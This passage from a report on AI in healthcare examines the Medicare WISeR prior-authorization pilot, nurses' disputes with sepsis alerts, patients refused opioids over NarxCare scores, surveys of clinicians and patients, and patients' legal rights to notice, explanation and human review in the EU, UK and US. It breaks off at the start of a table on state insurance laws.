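Delays are the best-documented problem. CMS says the companies should respond within 72 hours, but they missed this limit for a significant number of requests and left one unanswered for 83 days. CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson describes the letters and the replies in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*.

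| Company and state | CMS's complaint | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after CMS extended the deadline by a month | None in the release |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to providers or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said clinical review was unaffected |
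| Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and patterns of denial that raised questions | None in the release |

Three of these complaints concern late or missing paperwork. CMS questioned the decisions themselves only in its letter to Virtix. It later required Virtix to submit a plan for correcting its missed deadlines, as the law firm Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) explains. The letters show that CMS was supervising the companies, but not what happened to individual patients.

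Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. In Washington, one company approved 47% of the requests it decided up to 30 March, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report*. In Texas, PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* gives an approval rate of about 62% on first submission, rising to 84% after review.

For comparison, Medicare Advantage insurers refused about 6% of prior authorization requests in 2023. The gap is partly due to CMS choosing services for the pilot that it already suspected were overused. Counting decisions instead of patients can also make the approval rate look worse. If a company refuses a request twice for missing documents and then approves it, two-thirds of its decisions are refusals, but the patient gets the treatment. This probably matters, because in Texas more than half of the requests that failed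 at first succeeded later.

The difference between Texas and Washington is harder to explain, because companies in both states are supposed to apply Medicare's existing coverage rules. Local rules and the mix of services may account for some of it. Having independent doctors review a random sample of refusals from each state would show how much depends on which company handles the request.

The released records contain little about AI. EFF had asked for any tests of the software for accuracy, bias or invented information. The EFF case page lists contracts, status reports, company applications and a guide to quality audits among the documents released, but no such tests. CMS is still producing records, so some may still appear. It would also help to know how often the companies' clinicians disagreed with the software, because reviewers in the experiments described earlier often accepted wrong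 advice. In a June letter to CMS, the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026) complained that the agency had not released comprehensive data on the pilot.

The software was not ready in at least one state, Ohio. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it had not fully tested its system and would automatically approve every request until it finished the work. Some features were still incomplete in April. Any harm to Ohio patients in the early weeks may therefore have come more from a broken portal than from an algorithm that judged their treatment unnecessary.

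The main official ruling against WISeR concerns procedure, as in Arkansas. The health department had argued that the notice launching the pilot was only guidance, but in May 2026 GAO concluded that it was a rule and that the department should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. GAO did not assess whether the companies' decisions were correct, and the pilot continued. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it.

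In a June 2025 planning document, CMS considered adding more urgent services in later years, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. A three-week backlog would be far more dangerous for some patients who need these services than for most people waiting for a nerve stimulator.

### Fewer treatments, for unknown reasons

The first independent estimate of WISeR's effect on care appeared in October 2026, in a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*. The researchers, from the University of Minnesota and Brown University, used a dataset covering 310 million patient records. They compared how use of the selected services changed between January and June in the six pilot states and in other states. Relative to the other states, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other selected services by 19.5%.

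This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed equally everywhere. For example, if injections fell from 100 to 88 a week in the pilot states but rose from 100 to 103 elsewhere, the relative fall would be about 15%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that the researchers saw no significant change in services that did not need approval. That makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall, and less likely that patients in those states were seeing doctors less often.

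The researchers could not determine whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. A 15% fall could affect thousands of people. Some probably avoided a pointless injection and others probably stayed in pain, but the proportions are unknown. To find out, researchers would need to follow patients who did not get the treatment and measure their pain, use of other drugs and whether they later needed surgery.

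Some of the treatments may only have been delayed. In an April survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association, hospitals reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. If every patient in the pilot states had waited four weeks longer than usual but eventually received the treatment, about four weeks' worth of procedures would have moved out of the first half of the year, lowering a 26-week count by about 15% without any lasting refusals. A fall caused by delay would largely disappear in the following months, so figures for the second half of 2026 should help to show how much of the actual fall was due to delay.

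The comparison also measures the effect of the whole scheme, not just the AI. Before the pilot, doctors in these states could provide most of these services without asking for approval. Some may have stopped offering them because of the paperwork or because they expected a refusal, which could also have happened if humans had reviewed every request without software. Ohio offers a possible check. If injections fell as much there as in the other states while Innovaccer was automatically approving every request, the software's judgements cannot have been the reason.

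CMS could separate the two effects more reliably by randomly selecting half of the requests in each state and showing clinicians the software's assessment only for those. Comparing refusal rates between the two groups would show whether the software led clinicians to refuse more care. Independent doctors could then review a sample of approvals and refusals from both groups to judge whether the additional refusals were justified.

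## What nurses, doctors and patients report

Insurance claims and hospital records rarely show what happened when someone at the bedside disagreed with a model. Nurses, doctors and patients can describe these disagreements, but they usually give only their own side, and the hospital or manufacturer often disputes part of the account.

### Two nurses and their sepsis alerts

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse and union representative at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told *The Wall Street Journal* in June 2023 about an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises her account. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong, because the algorithm had not allowed for the patient's leukaemia. She understood that she had to follow the hospital's sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an exception, and that she could face discipline if she overrode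 the alert and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which could have exposed him to infection and added to his costs. The test was negative for sepsis.

UC Davis told the newspaper that it recommends such protocols but does not require them, and that a nurse who disagrees with an algorithm should contact the doctor. It said it disciplines nurses for overriding an algorithm only if they act "blatantly against standards of care". The two sides agree that a doctor would be involved, but disagree on whether the nurse risks punishment. Beebe acted on her belief that she did, even if she was mistaken about the policy.

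Taking blood may still have been the right decision, even though the result was negative. In the Michigan study of Epic's first sepsis model, about 12% of hospital stays with an alert involved sepsis. UC Davis may have used different software, but at that level of risk a blood test is worthwhile if missing sepsis is more than about seven times as bad as an unnecessary blood draw, and most people would think it is far worse. Beebe's objection is stronger if the leukaemia explained the abnormal readings, though leukaemia also makes patients more vulnerable to infection. The diagnosis was presumably already in the patient's record, so a doctor could have taken it into account by reading the file, without a new examination.

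Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, learned the decisive fact about one patient by looking at her. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, he was helping in the emergency department a few years ago when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis while he was still listening to the ambulance report. The supervising charge nurse told him to take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

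When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing. He warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

In an earlier version of the story, in Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), the woman received a slow infusion of fluids instead. She may have received both treatments, or one account may be wrong. The hospital would not comment on the case, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) gives no date for it. Nobody can know whether the standard dose would have harmed her. In both versions, Hart examined the woman and recognised that she was a dialysis patient, a more senior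 nurse still wanted to follow the protocol, and it took a doctor to change the treatment. Hart had to defy a supervisor before the doctor intervened.

The alert may have been correct. It flagged possible sepsis, and the protocol then required the standard dose of fluids, with no exception for kidney failure. A more accurate model would not have solved this problem, because that dose could also harm a dialysis patient who really has sepsis.

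### What the sensors did not measure

Beebe's best-supported criticism concerns the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. UC Davis introduced it on her bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. Nurses who asked what it was for were told that it could help detect bleeding in the brain early. Beebe objected that these measurements change late in a stroke. Earlier signs can include difficulty waking, slurred speech and loss of balance, none of which the device measures.

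The hospital stopped using the BioButton after about a year. Beebe says nurses noticed the sickest patients sooner than the device did. UC Davis says only that the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitoring, which partly confirms her account.

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, estimates that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. Staff must check each one at the bedside and can disagree with it after examining the patient, but the checks take them away from patients already known to be at high risk. If Mitchell's estimate is right, these alerts are much more accurate than the sepsis alerts described earlier, but he says his colleagues still have trouble trusting them. Kaiser says it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams.

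A nurse's worry can be useful data. Researchers at Columbia University built a model called Concern, which scores patients by how often nurses check on them and by notes such as "seems off". Becker's Hospital Review reports that in initial results the model flagged deterioration 5 to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods. But a hospital that used it to justify fewer bedside checks would be removing the information the model depends on.

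### Patients refused opioids after a high score

NarxCare is software that summarises a patient's prescriptions for controlled drugs, using registers kept by US states. Its maker, Bamboo Health, describes two kinds of score in *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*. Three Narx Scores rank the patient's use of narcotics, sedatives and stimulants against that of other people in the state's register. An Overdose Risk Score, from 0 to 999, uses 10 inputs to compare the patient's prescriptions with those of people who died of an accidental overdose.

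Elizabeth Amirault has chronic pain from several conditions. In August 2022, while waiting at a hospital in Fort Wayne, Indiana, for an MRI before a hip replacement, she told a nurse practitioner she was in severe pain. In KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, she recalls him replying, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics."

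WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) describes how Kathryn, who gave only her middle name, went to a Michigan hospital in July 2020 with severe pain from endometriosis. Doctors performed an ultrasound, admitted her for observation and gave her opioids. On the fourth day a staff member told her that the opioids would stop, mentioned the high scores in her chart and said she needed help "that is not pain-related". The hospital discharged her while she was still in pain. About two weeks later her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report.

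Kathryn suspects that her dogs' prescriptions raised her score. A vet had prescribed them opioids and sedatives, and the register lists such prescriptions under the owner's name. The company, then called Appriss, said it was "very rare" for pets' prescriptions to drive up a score. Kathryn also took a benzodiazepine, a sedative that is riskier when taken with opioids, so her doctors may have had another reason for caution. Still, they could have distinguished the dogs' drugs from hers by asking a few questions.

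Talking to a pharmacist helped Ryan Ward, who lives in Florida and takes buprenorphine, an opioid that treats addiction and greatly reduces the risk of fatal overdose. In 2018 six pharmacies refused to fill his prescription. He told the pharmacist at the next one what had happened. The pharmacist found a very high Overdose Risk Score on his record, realized it made no sense to refuse him a drug that helps prevent overdoses, and filled the prescription.

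Speaking to a clinician in person does not always help. Beverly Schechtman says that when she had kidney stones in 2017, a hospital doctor questioned her and learned that she had been sexually abused as a child. He then refused her intravenous pain relief on the grounds that the abuse put her at higher risk of addiction, though she had taken opioids on and off for about 20 years without becoming addicted. The Opioid Risk Tool, a widely used questionnaire, originally counted sexual abuse as a risk factor for women but not for men. The doctor applied a similar rule, whether or not he had used the questionnaire.

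In the NarxCare cases, clinicians could override the score. Bamboo Health says nobody should refuse a patient medication solely because of its scores, and that the Overdose Risk Score does not predict whether a patient will overdose. In 2023 the company said NarxCare was exempt from FDA regulation because it makes no clinical recommendations, according to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023).

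Prescribers have reasons to defer to a high score despite the company's advice. WIRED reports that most states require them to consult the register, that police can search it in some states, and that doctors risk prosecution if they prescribe to patients deemed high risk. A doctor who prescribes despite a high score may have to justify the decision to investigators, while one who wrongly refuses treatment is less likely to be penalized.

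Patients cannot see their own NarxCare report. They can ask the state for the prescription data behind it and have mistakes corrected, but this might not have helped Kathryn, since registers routinely list pets' prescriptions under the owner's name.

The accuracy of NarxCare's Overdose Risk Score is also hard for outsiders to check. Angela Kilby, an economist at Northeastern University, built a similar model from insurance records. Of the patients it ranked in the top 1% for risk, only 11% had a diagnosis of opioid addiction. Her model used different data and predicted addiction instead of overdose, so NarxCare's error rate could be higher or lower.

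### Why false reassurance produces few stories

In all of these accounts, a model flagged somebody. Well-documented accounts of a patient harmed by a model's wrong "low risk" result are much harder to find. The Florida man alleges something similar in his lawsuit against OpenAI, but the claim is unproven.

A better-documented case comes from an investigation by HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, into the online forms that patients use to contact their GP. Pulse describes a patient with a history of skin cancer whose second form did not flag that history. The request went into the routine queue, which delayed the diagnosis of a new cancer. Pulse mentions no predictive model, so the case shows harmful under-triage but is not evidence against AI. HSSIB found a small number of incidents involving the forms, some of them fatal, and thought many others had probably gone unreported.

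Models wrongly rate some patients as low-risk. Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’* describes a study of Epic's opioid risk score. Of 2,362 patients who had an overdose or an addiction diagnosis, the score had flagged only 185, or about 8%. The researchers could count the 2,177 it missed because they had outcomes for the whole group, but any one of those patients, or a doctor treating them, would have had no reason to suspect the score.

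Staff may not notice when a model fails to raise an alert. Hart could describe a flag that appeared on a screen, but if the same system had failed to flag a patient who later collapsed, the nurse might never have thought about the software. Many patients don't know that a model is involved. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which only 16% of US adults said a provider had used AI in their care, while 46% were not sure.

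As with skin lesions, false alarms are easier to discover than missed diagnoses. Fortune (2025) reported one false diagnosis that arose when a GP practice let errors by an AI tool called Annie into an NHS patient's record.

Even when a miss is discovered, somebody has to prove that the model contributed. The law firm Hill Dickinson warns in *AI in healthcare and implications for inquests* (2026) that coroners may need expert evidence to establish how a model's output influenced a clinician and whether it contributed to a death. They would need to know what score the clinician saw and what the clinician would have done without it. If the clinician also thought the patient was well, an investigator may record a human error. The shortage of individual stories is therefore very weak evidence that this kind of harm is rare.

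### How often nurses say they disagree

National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, reported in 2023 on a survey of 1,042 registered nurses. In it, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed "were not in the best interest of patients". Of these nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. That means about 160 nurses, or 16% of the sample, had faced a prompt they thought was wrong and could not override on their own.

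This result cannot be used to calculate the software's error rate. A nurse who had one such prompt in her career counts the same as a nurse who gets one every shift, and the survey did not check whether the nurses were right. In the emergency departments described earlier, nurses who often disagreed with the triage software made worse decisions than the software alone.

National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 of its members between January and March 2024. Half said their employer used algorithms to rate how ill patients were and predict how much nursing they would need. Of those, 69% said the ratings did not match their own assessments. Cathy Kennedy, a vice president of the union, said the software underrated several patients on each unit every day, which left too few nurses to look after them. If she is right, this kind of false reassurance is common, though it affects a ward's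 staffing rather than an individual patient's diagnosis.

In hospitals that used scores to predict outcomes or complications, 40% of nurses said they could not change the score to reflect their own judgement. This is less serious than having to obey the score. A nurse cannot change a patient's NEWS2 total, for example, but can still call a doctor about a patient whose total is low.

The union wants hospitals to stop introducing AI for now, and nurses with complaints may have been more willing to answer its survey. A larger survey by McKinsey and the American Nurses Foundation, with 7,200 responses, found both optimism about AI tools and concern about the quality of care. Surveys that ask about disagreements with AI also miss nurses who defer to it too readily, because those nurses would have no conflict to report. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan and is another vice president of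 the union, says newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

### What physicians worry about

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, conducted in January and February 2026, 72% of 1,342 physicians said they used AI in their practice for at least one of 17 purposes. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%). Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. Most physicians who used AI were therefore not using it for decisions where it might displace their judgement of a patient.

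The survey also asked 1,163 physicians whether AI would lead to a loss of skills, and 88% were at least mildly concerned. While 70% were very or somewhat concerned about medical students and trainees, only 28% felt that way about their own skills. Physicians in their first 10 years of practice worried about themselves more often (35%) than those with over 30 years' experience (21%). Because these answers measure only concern, the Polish colonoscopy study is more direct evidence of an actual decline in skills, despite its limitations.

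### What patients say they want

The Pew survey and other recent US surveys asked about different things. SSRS polled adults for Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026), and Medical Economics (2026) reported two surveys about diagnosis.

| Source | Sample | What people said |
|---|---|---|
| Yam and colleagues | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | 81% think a provider should tell them if AI is used to make a diagnosis |
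| Yam and colleagues | Same survey | 63% want more say over whether AI is used in their care, and 21% are comfortable with the say they have |
| SSRS | 1,007 US adults, January 2026 | 42% are open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024 |
| Medical Economics | Two nationally representative surveys, reported January 2026 | 17% trust AI as much as a human expert to diagnose health problems |

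None of these results shows how many people want to be examined by a human. Someone who distrusts diagnosis by AI alone might be satisfied if a doctor reviewed the photograph, and someone who wants to be told when AI is used might not object to its use.

Many patients seem to want a doctor who uses AI. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 62.0% of 12,652 patients were positive about hospitals that use AI to assist with diagnosis. The review *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* identified nine studies that compared AI alone, a doctor alone and a doctor using AI. Most patients preferred the doctor using AI.

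Patients and physicians appear to differ on disclosure of AI use. In the Pew survey, 72% of adults said it was extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about using AI. The American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven kinds of regulation by how much each would increase their trust in AI and willingness to adopt it, and rules on disclosure to patients came last on average. Physicians could still think disclosure is right, since the question was only about what would encourage them to use AI.

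### When seeing a human means waiting

When a survey does not mention waiting times, people can say they prefer a doctor without considering whether they would wait longer for one. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, asked 802 Australians to choose between imaginary screening programmes that differed in features such as the role of AI, its accuracy and the wait for results. On average, participants would accept AI in place of one of the two radiologists if results came 10 days faster. They would need results 21 days faster to accept triage by AI, in which no specialist looks at the mammograms it rates as very low risk. The published figures imply that they would accept AI alone if results came about 38 days faster.

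Australian women wait about two weeks for their results, so even an instant result would not make up for losing the specialist in the last two cases. That is the average preference, but participants differed. About 42% were strongly against AI, while 40% cared most about its accuracy and had no strong view on how the service used it.

A smaller experiment, *Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Screening* (Jagemann, 2024), found that price could matter as much as waiting time. Its 126 participants in Germany chose between skin checks by a doctor or AI at different prices and waiting times. Adding up the published preference scores suggests that the average participant would slightly prefer a free check by a doctor in four weeks to a free check by AI immediately. If the doctor charged €10, the two options would be about equally attractive, and at €25 the participant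 would prefer AI. The participants were recruited through social contacts and had a median age of 29, so older patients might pay more to see a doctor.

Who carries out an examination matters to patients even when AI is not the alternative. In *Preferences for community-based asynchronous-review eye clinics in the UK*, 44% of 389 respondents ranked who they would see and how they would get their results as the most important feature of a clinic. Appointment delays came second. The study treated who patients would see and how they would get results as a single feature, so it does not show how much each mattered.

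People may behave differently when the choice is real. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment by Longoni and colleagues that offered people a free diagnosis of their stress levels. 40% enrolled when a human would provide the diagnosis and 26% when a computer would, although both groups received the same information about accuracy. This is evidence that people are reluctant to use AI, but it doesn't show how long they would wait to avoid it.

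Patients in actual services have been more accepting. Pearce and colleagues predicted that some ways of introducing AI could cut participation in breast screening by up to 22%, but they note that few women have dropped out of trials. In the Swedish trial a radiologist still read every mammogram, so those women were not accepting screening by AI alone. Most patients consented to DERM at the two hospitals that used it autonomously, though they might not have chosen it over an equally quick appointment with a dermatologist.

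The largest survey of what people say they have done after consulting AI is West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), which covers 5,660 US adults surveyed from October to December 2025. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 84% still saw a provider, but 14% skipped a visit because of the AI's response. West Health projects this to about 14 million adults, which seems too high because 14% of the 66 million adults it estimates have ever used AI for health advice is only about 9 million.

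Many of these users had limited access to a doctor. In the same group, 27% said they had turned to AI because they did not want to pay for a visit, 16% because they could not see a provider, and 21% because a provider had dismissed or ignored them. Among people earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% said they could not afford a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. Their use of AI therefore does not show that they would prefer it to a doctor they could afford and see promptly. The survey did not establish what happened to the people who skipped a visit, some of whom may have needed one.

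## What patients can demand under present law

In most countries, patients can refuse an assessment by software. In some, they can require a hospital or insurer to have a person check the software's decision. A right to be examined by a clinician is much rarer. The clearest example is a 1986 US law on emergency departments. The table shows what patients can demand under each set of rules, and from whom.

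| Rules | Notice | Explanation | Human review | Human examination | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | If software alone decided | If software alone decided | If software alone decided | No | Hospital or insurer |
| EU AI Act | For some systems, from December 2027 | For some systems, start date arguable | No | No | Organisation using the system |
| Italian health rules | Yes | No | A doctor must decide | No | Doctor or hospital |
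| UK data protection law | If no human was meaningfully involved | Limited | If no human was meaningfully involved | No | NHS trust or insurer |
| US law on treatment | In some states | Rarely | No | No | Clinician |
| US emergency department law | No | No | Yes | Yes, a screening examination | Hospital |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Of the denial, not of AI use | Of the denial | Yes | No | Insurer, then an independent reviewer |
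| California insurance law | Of the denial | Of the denial | Yes | No | Insurer |

### Decisions that software takes alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities count decisions about access to health services as significant. A patient could therefore use Article 22 against a hospital that let software discharge them without any clinician looking at the case.

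The right has exceptions, which are narrower for health data. A hospital may let software make the decision if the patient explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. If the hospital relies on consent, the patient can still obtain "human intervention", give their view and contest the decision. Other articles entitle them to know that the decision is automated and to receive meaningful information about its logic. The regulation does not define human intervention as an examination, so a dermatologist who reopened the file and looked again at the photograph would probably satisfy the requirement.

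These protections do not apply if a clinician takes a real part in the decision. Ankolekar (2026) points out in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that most medical AI therefore falls outside Article 22, so the human oversight meant to protect patients can weaken their claim to an explanation.

The guidelines are meant to stop organisations from avoiding Article 22 with a token signature. The human involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. This would exclude a doctor who approved refusals in batches without opening the files. Many doctors in the experiments described earlier thought about the case and then deferred to a wrong answer. A doctor who did this after opening the file would be much harder to exclude, because they took part in the decision, even if the patient did not benefit.

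### When another organisation's score decides

A judgment about credit scores may bring some of these cases back within Article 22. A German bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained the general method but withheld the weightings as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

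In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The EU judges were concerned about a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the credit agency would otherwise have had no duty to.

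Suppose a European health insurer buys predictions of how long patients will need rehabilitation, and stops paying for 97 of every 100 patients who are predicted to be ready to leave. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the company that made the predictions has probably taken automated decisions, even if an employee of the insurer signed every refusal. A patient could then demand an explanation from that company. The argument would be much weaker if the insurer stopped paying for only 60 of every 100, though the Court did not set a percentage.

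The ruling is harder to extend to hospitals. It concerns scores that determine whether someone gets, keeps or loses a contract, and a public hospital does not end a contract when it discharges a patient. Many software makers also process data on the hospital's behalf, which leaves the hospital responsible for explaining the decision, so the gap that worried the judges may not arise.

Patients also have trouble proving that a clinician simply deferred to the software. A dermatologist who agrees with accurate software 97% of the time may have assessed every patient independently, and hospital records seldom show otherwise.

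In February 2025 the Court dealt with trade secrets in a second case, in which a phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. UnitedHealth's patients in Minnesota, who say they were refused the nH Predict report because it was proprietary, have no equivalent right under US federal law.

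### The AI Act's duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the makers and users of systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can recognise automation bias, disregard an output or stop the system. Article 26 requires a hospital that uses one to assign oversight to trained staff with the authority to act. Regulators enforce these duties, and a patient cannot use them to demand that the overseer look at a particular case.

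Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives patients the right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if a clinician made the decision.

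This right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, although Ankolekar presents it as covering high-risk medical AI in general. The list includes triage systems for emergency healthcare patients, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare. It leaves out software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device, which would normally be the case for DERM or ChestLink. A patient could therefore use this right to ask why software put them at the back of an emergency department queue, but not why it cleared their mole. For health insurers, the list covers risk assessment and pricing but does not mention claims.

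Many of the Act's duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, sections 1 to 3 of chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products. National Law Review includes medical devices among those products. Articles 14 and 26 are in the postponed sections.

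Article 86 is in a different chapter, so a patient could argue that it has applied since August 2026. A hospital could reply that the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk have also been postponed, and that nobody can use the right until those rules apply.

### Italy's rule that a doctor decides

National health laws can go further. Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since October 2025, gives patients the right to know that AI is being used in their care. It allows AI to support prevention, diagnosis and treatment, but always leaves the decision to doctors. It also forbids using AI to restrict access to care on discriminatory grounds.

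An Italian hospital that let software discharge skin patients on its own would apparently break this law, even if every patient had consented. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the same hospital could rely on their consent. But the Italian law does not state how closely a doctor must review a case before deciding, or require the doctor to see the patient. A hospital could have one doctor approve a list of 50 discharges each morning, and a patient who wanted to challenge this would have to argue that the doctor had not really decided anything.

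The Oviedo Convention of 1997, an older treaty on medicine and human rights, is even less specific. The Council of Europe's *Report on the Application of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2024) considers how the convention's articles on consent, professional standards and the right to information bear on AI, and advises telling patients about the logic, scope and consequences of AI recommendations. This advice is addressed to governments and health services, and patients cannot enforce it. The UK has never signed the convention.

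### The UK after the 2025 changes

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, which took effect in February 2026, let organisations make many more significant decisions by software alone, provided people can get information about the decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

This relaxation mostly does not affect patients, because the Act keeps tight limits on decisions that use health data. An NHS trust that lets software decide alone still generally needs the patient's explicit consent, or legal authority for reasons of substantial public interest.

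The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so they could widen or narrow patients' rights without a new Act of Parliament. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it.

UK patients can also use the law on medical consent. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2015, doctors must tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A patient could argue that an appointment with a dermatologist is a reasonable alternative to assessment by software. But in 2023 the same court held that doctors need not mention an option if a responsible body of medical opinion would not consider it reasonable. Even if the doctor mentions the appointment, the patient can't insist on it. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2005 that patients may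 refuse treatment but may not demand treatment that their doctor considers clinically inappropriate.

### Consent and emergency care in the United States

US law on informed consent has the same limit. A clinician must tell the patient about a proposed procedure, its main risks and the alternatives, and the patient can say no. Suppose a clinic screens a diabetic woman for eye disease only with IDx-DR. She can refuse to be photographed, but the clinic does not have to find her an ophthalmologist. If her insurer won't pay for one, refusing may leave her with no eye test.

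It is also unclear whether consent law requires a doctor to mention AI. Many states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would, while others require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. Under the second standard, patients could cite the Pew survey described earlier, in which most adults wanted to be told. But a patient who sues must usually also show that a reasonable person would have refused if told, and that refusing would have prevented the injury. This is hard to show if the software was at least as accurate as the doctor.

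Some states have passed disclosure laws. AMA's *State Legislative Update* explains that Texas allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they disclose it to their patients. Morgan Lewis' *Ain't Done Yet* (2025) describes California's AB 3030, which covers messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health. These messages must include a disclaimer and explain how to contact a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them first. The law does not cover a sepsis model's score, because the score is not a message of this kind.

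Mental health rules are stricter. A 2026 Maine law bars licensed mental health professionals from using AI to make treatment decisions or to interact with patients independently (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*). From January 2027, Arizona will require behavioural health professionals to obtain and document informed consent before providing services that involve AI.

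The strongest US right to an examination applies in emergency departments. Under the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986, hospitals that take part in Medicare must give anyone who comes to the department asking for care an "appropriate medical screening examination". Federal regulations require qualified individuals to conduct it, and official guidance distinguishes it from triage. A model can therefore lengthen a patient's wait by assigning them to ESI level 5, but the hospital may not send the patient home on that basis alone. Patients harmed by a violation can sue the hospital.

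This right does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. A nurse may conduct the examination if the hospital's rules allow it. Courts have generally asked whether the hospital screened the patient the same way it screens others with similar symptoms. If every examiner used the same flawed software and followed its advice, a patient would have trouble showing unequal treatment and might have to sue for malpractice instead.

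### Who may refuse to pay

US law gives patients more say over insurers' decisions than over clinicians' use of AI. A 2023 rule bars Medicare Advantage plans from deciding what is medically necessary with software that ignores the patient's circumstances, and requires a health professional to review every denial for lack of medical necessity (KFF, *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, 2026).

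In 2024 guidance, CMS applied the rule to a case much like the one alleged about nH Predict. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but it can't stop paying based on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient's condition and find that they no longer qualify for that level of care. The guidance does not require the insurer's reviewer to see the patient, so the reassessment can rely on notes from the nursing home.

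California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is stricter about who decides, and bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care based even partly on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law still lets software sort requests and highlight information, so a reviewer may see the software's assessment before reading the file.

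By April 2026, nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions, according to Digital Health Insights. Differences in their wording affect how much attention a patient's file gets. The table draws on Silverboard and colleagues and, for Iowa, on RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*.

| State law | In force from | What a human must do | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
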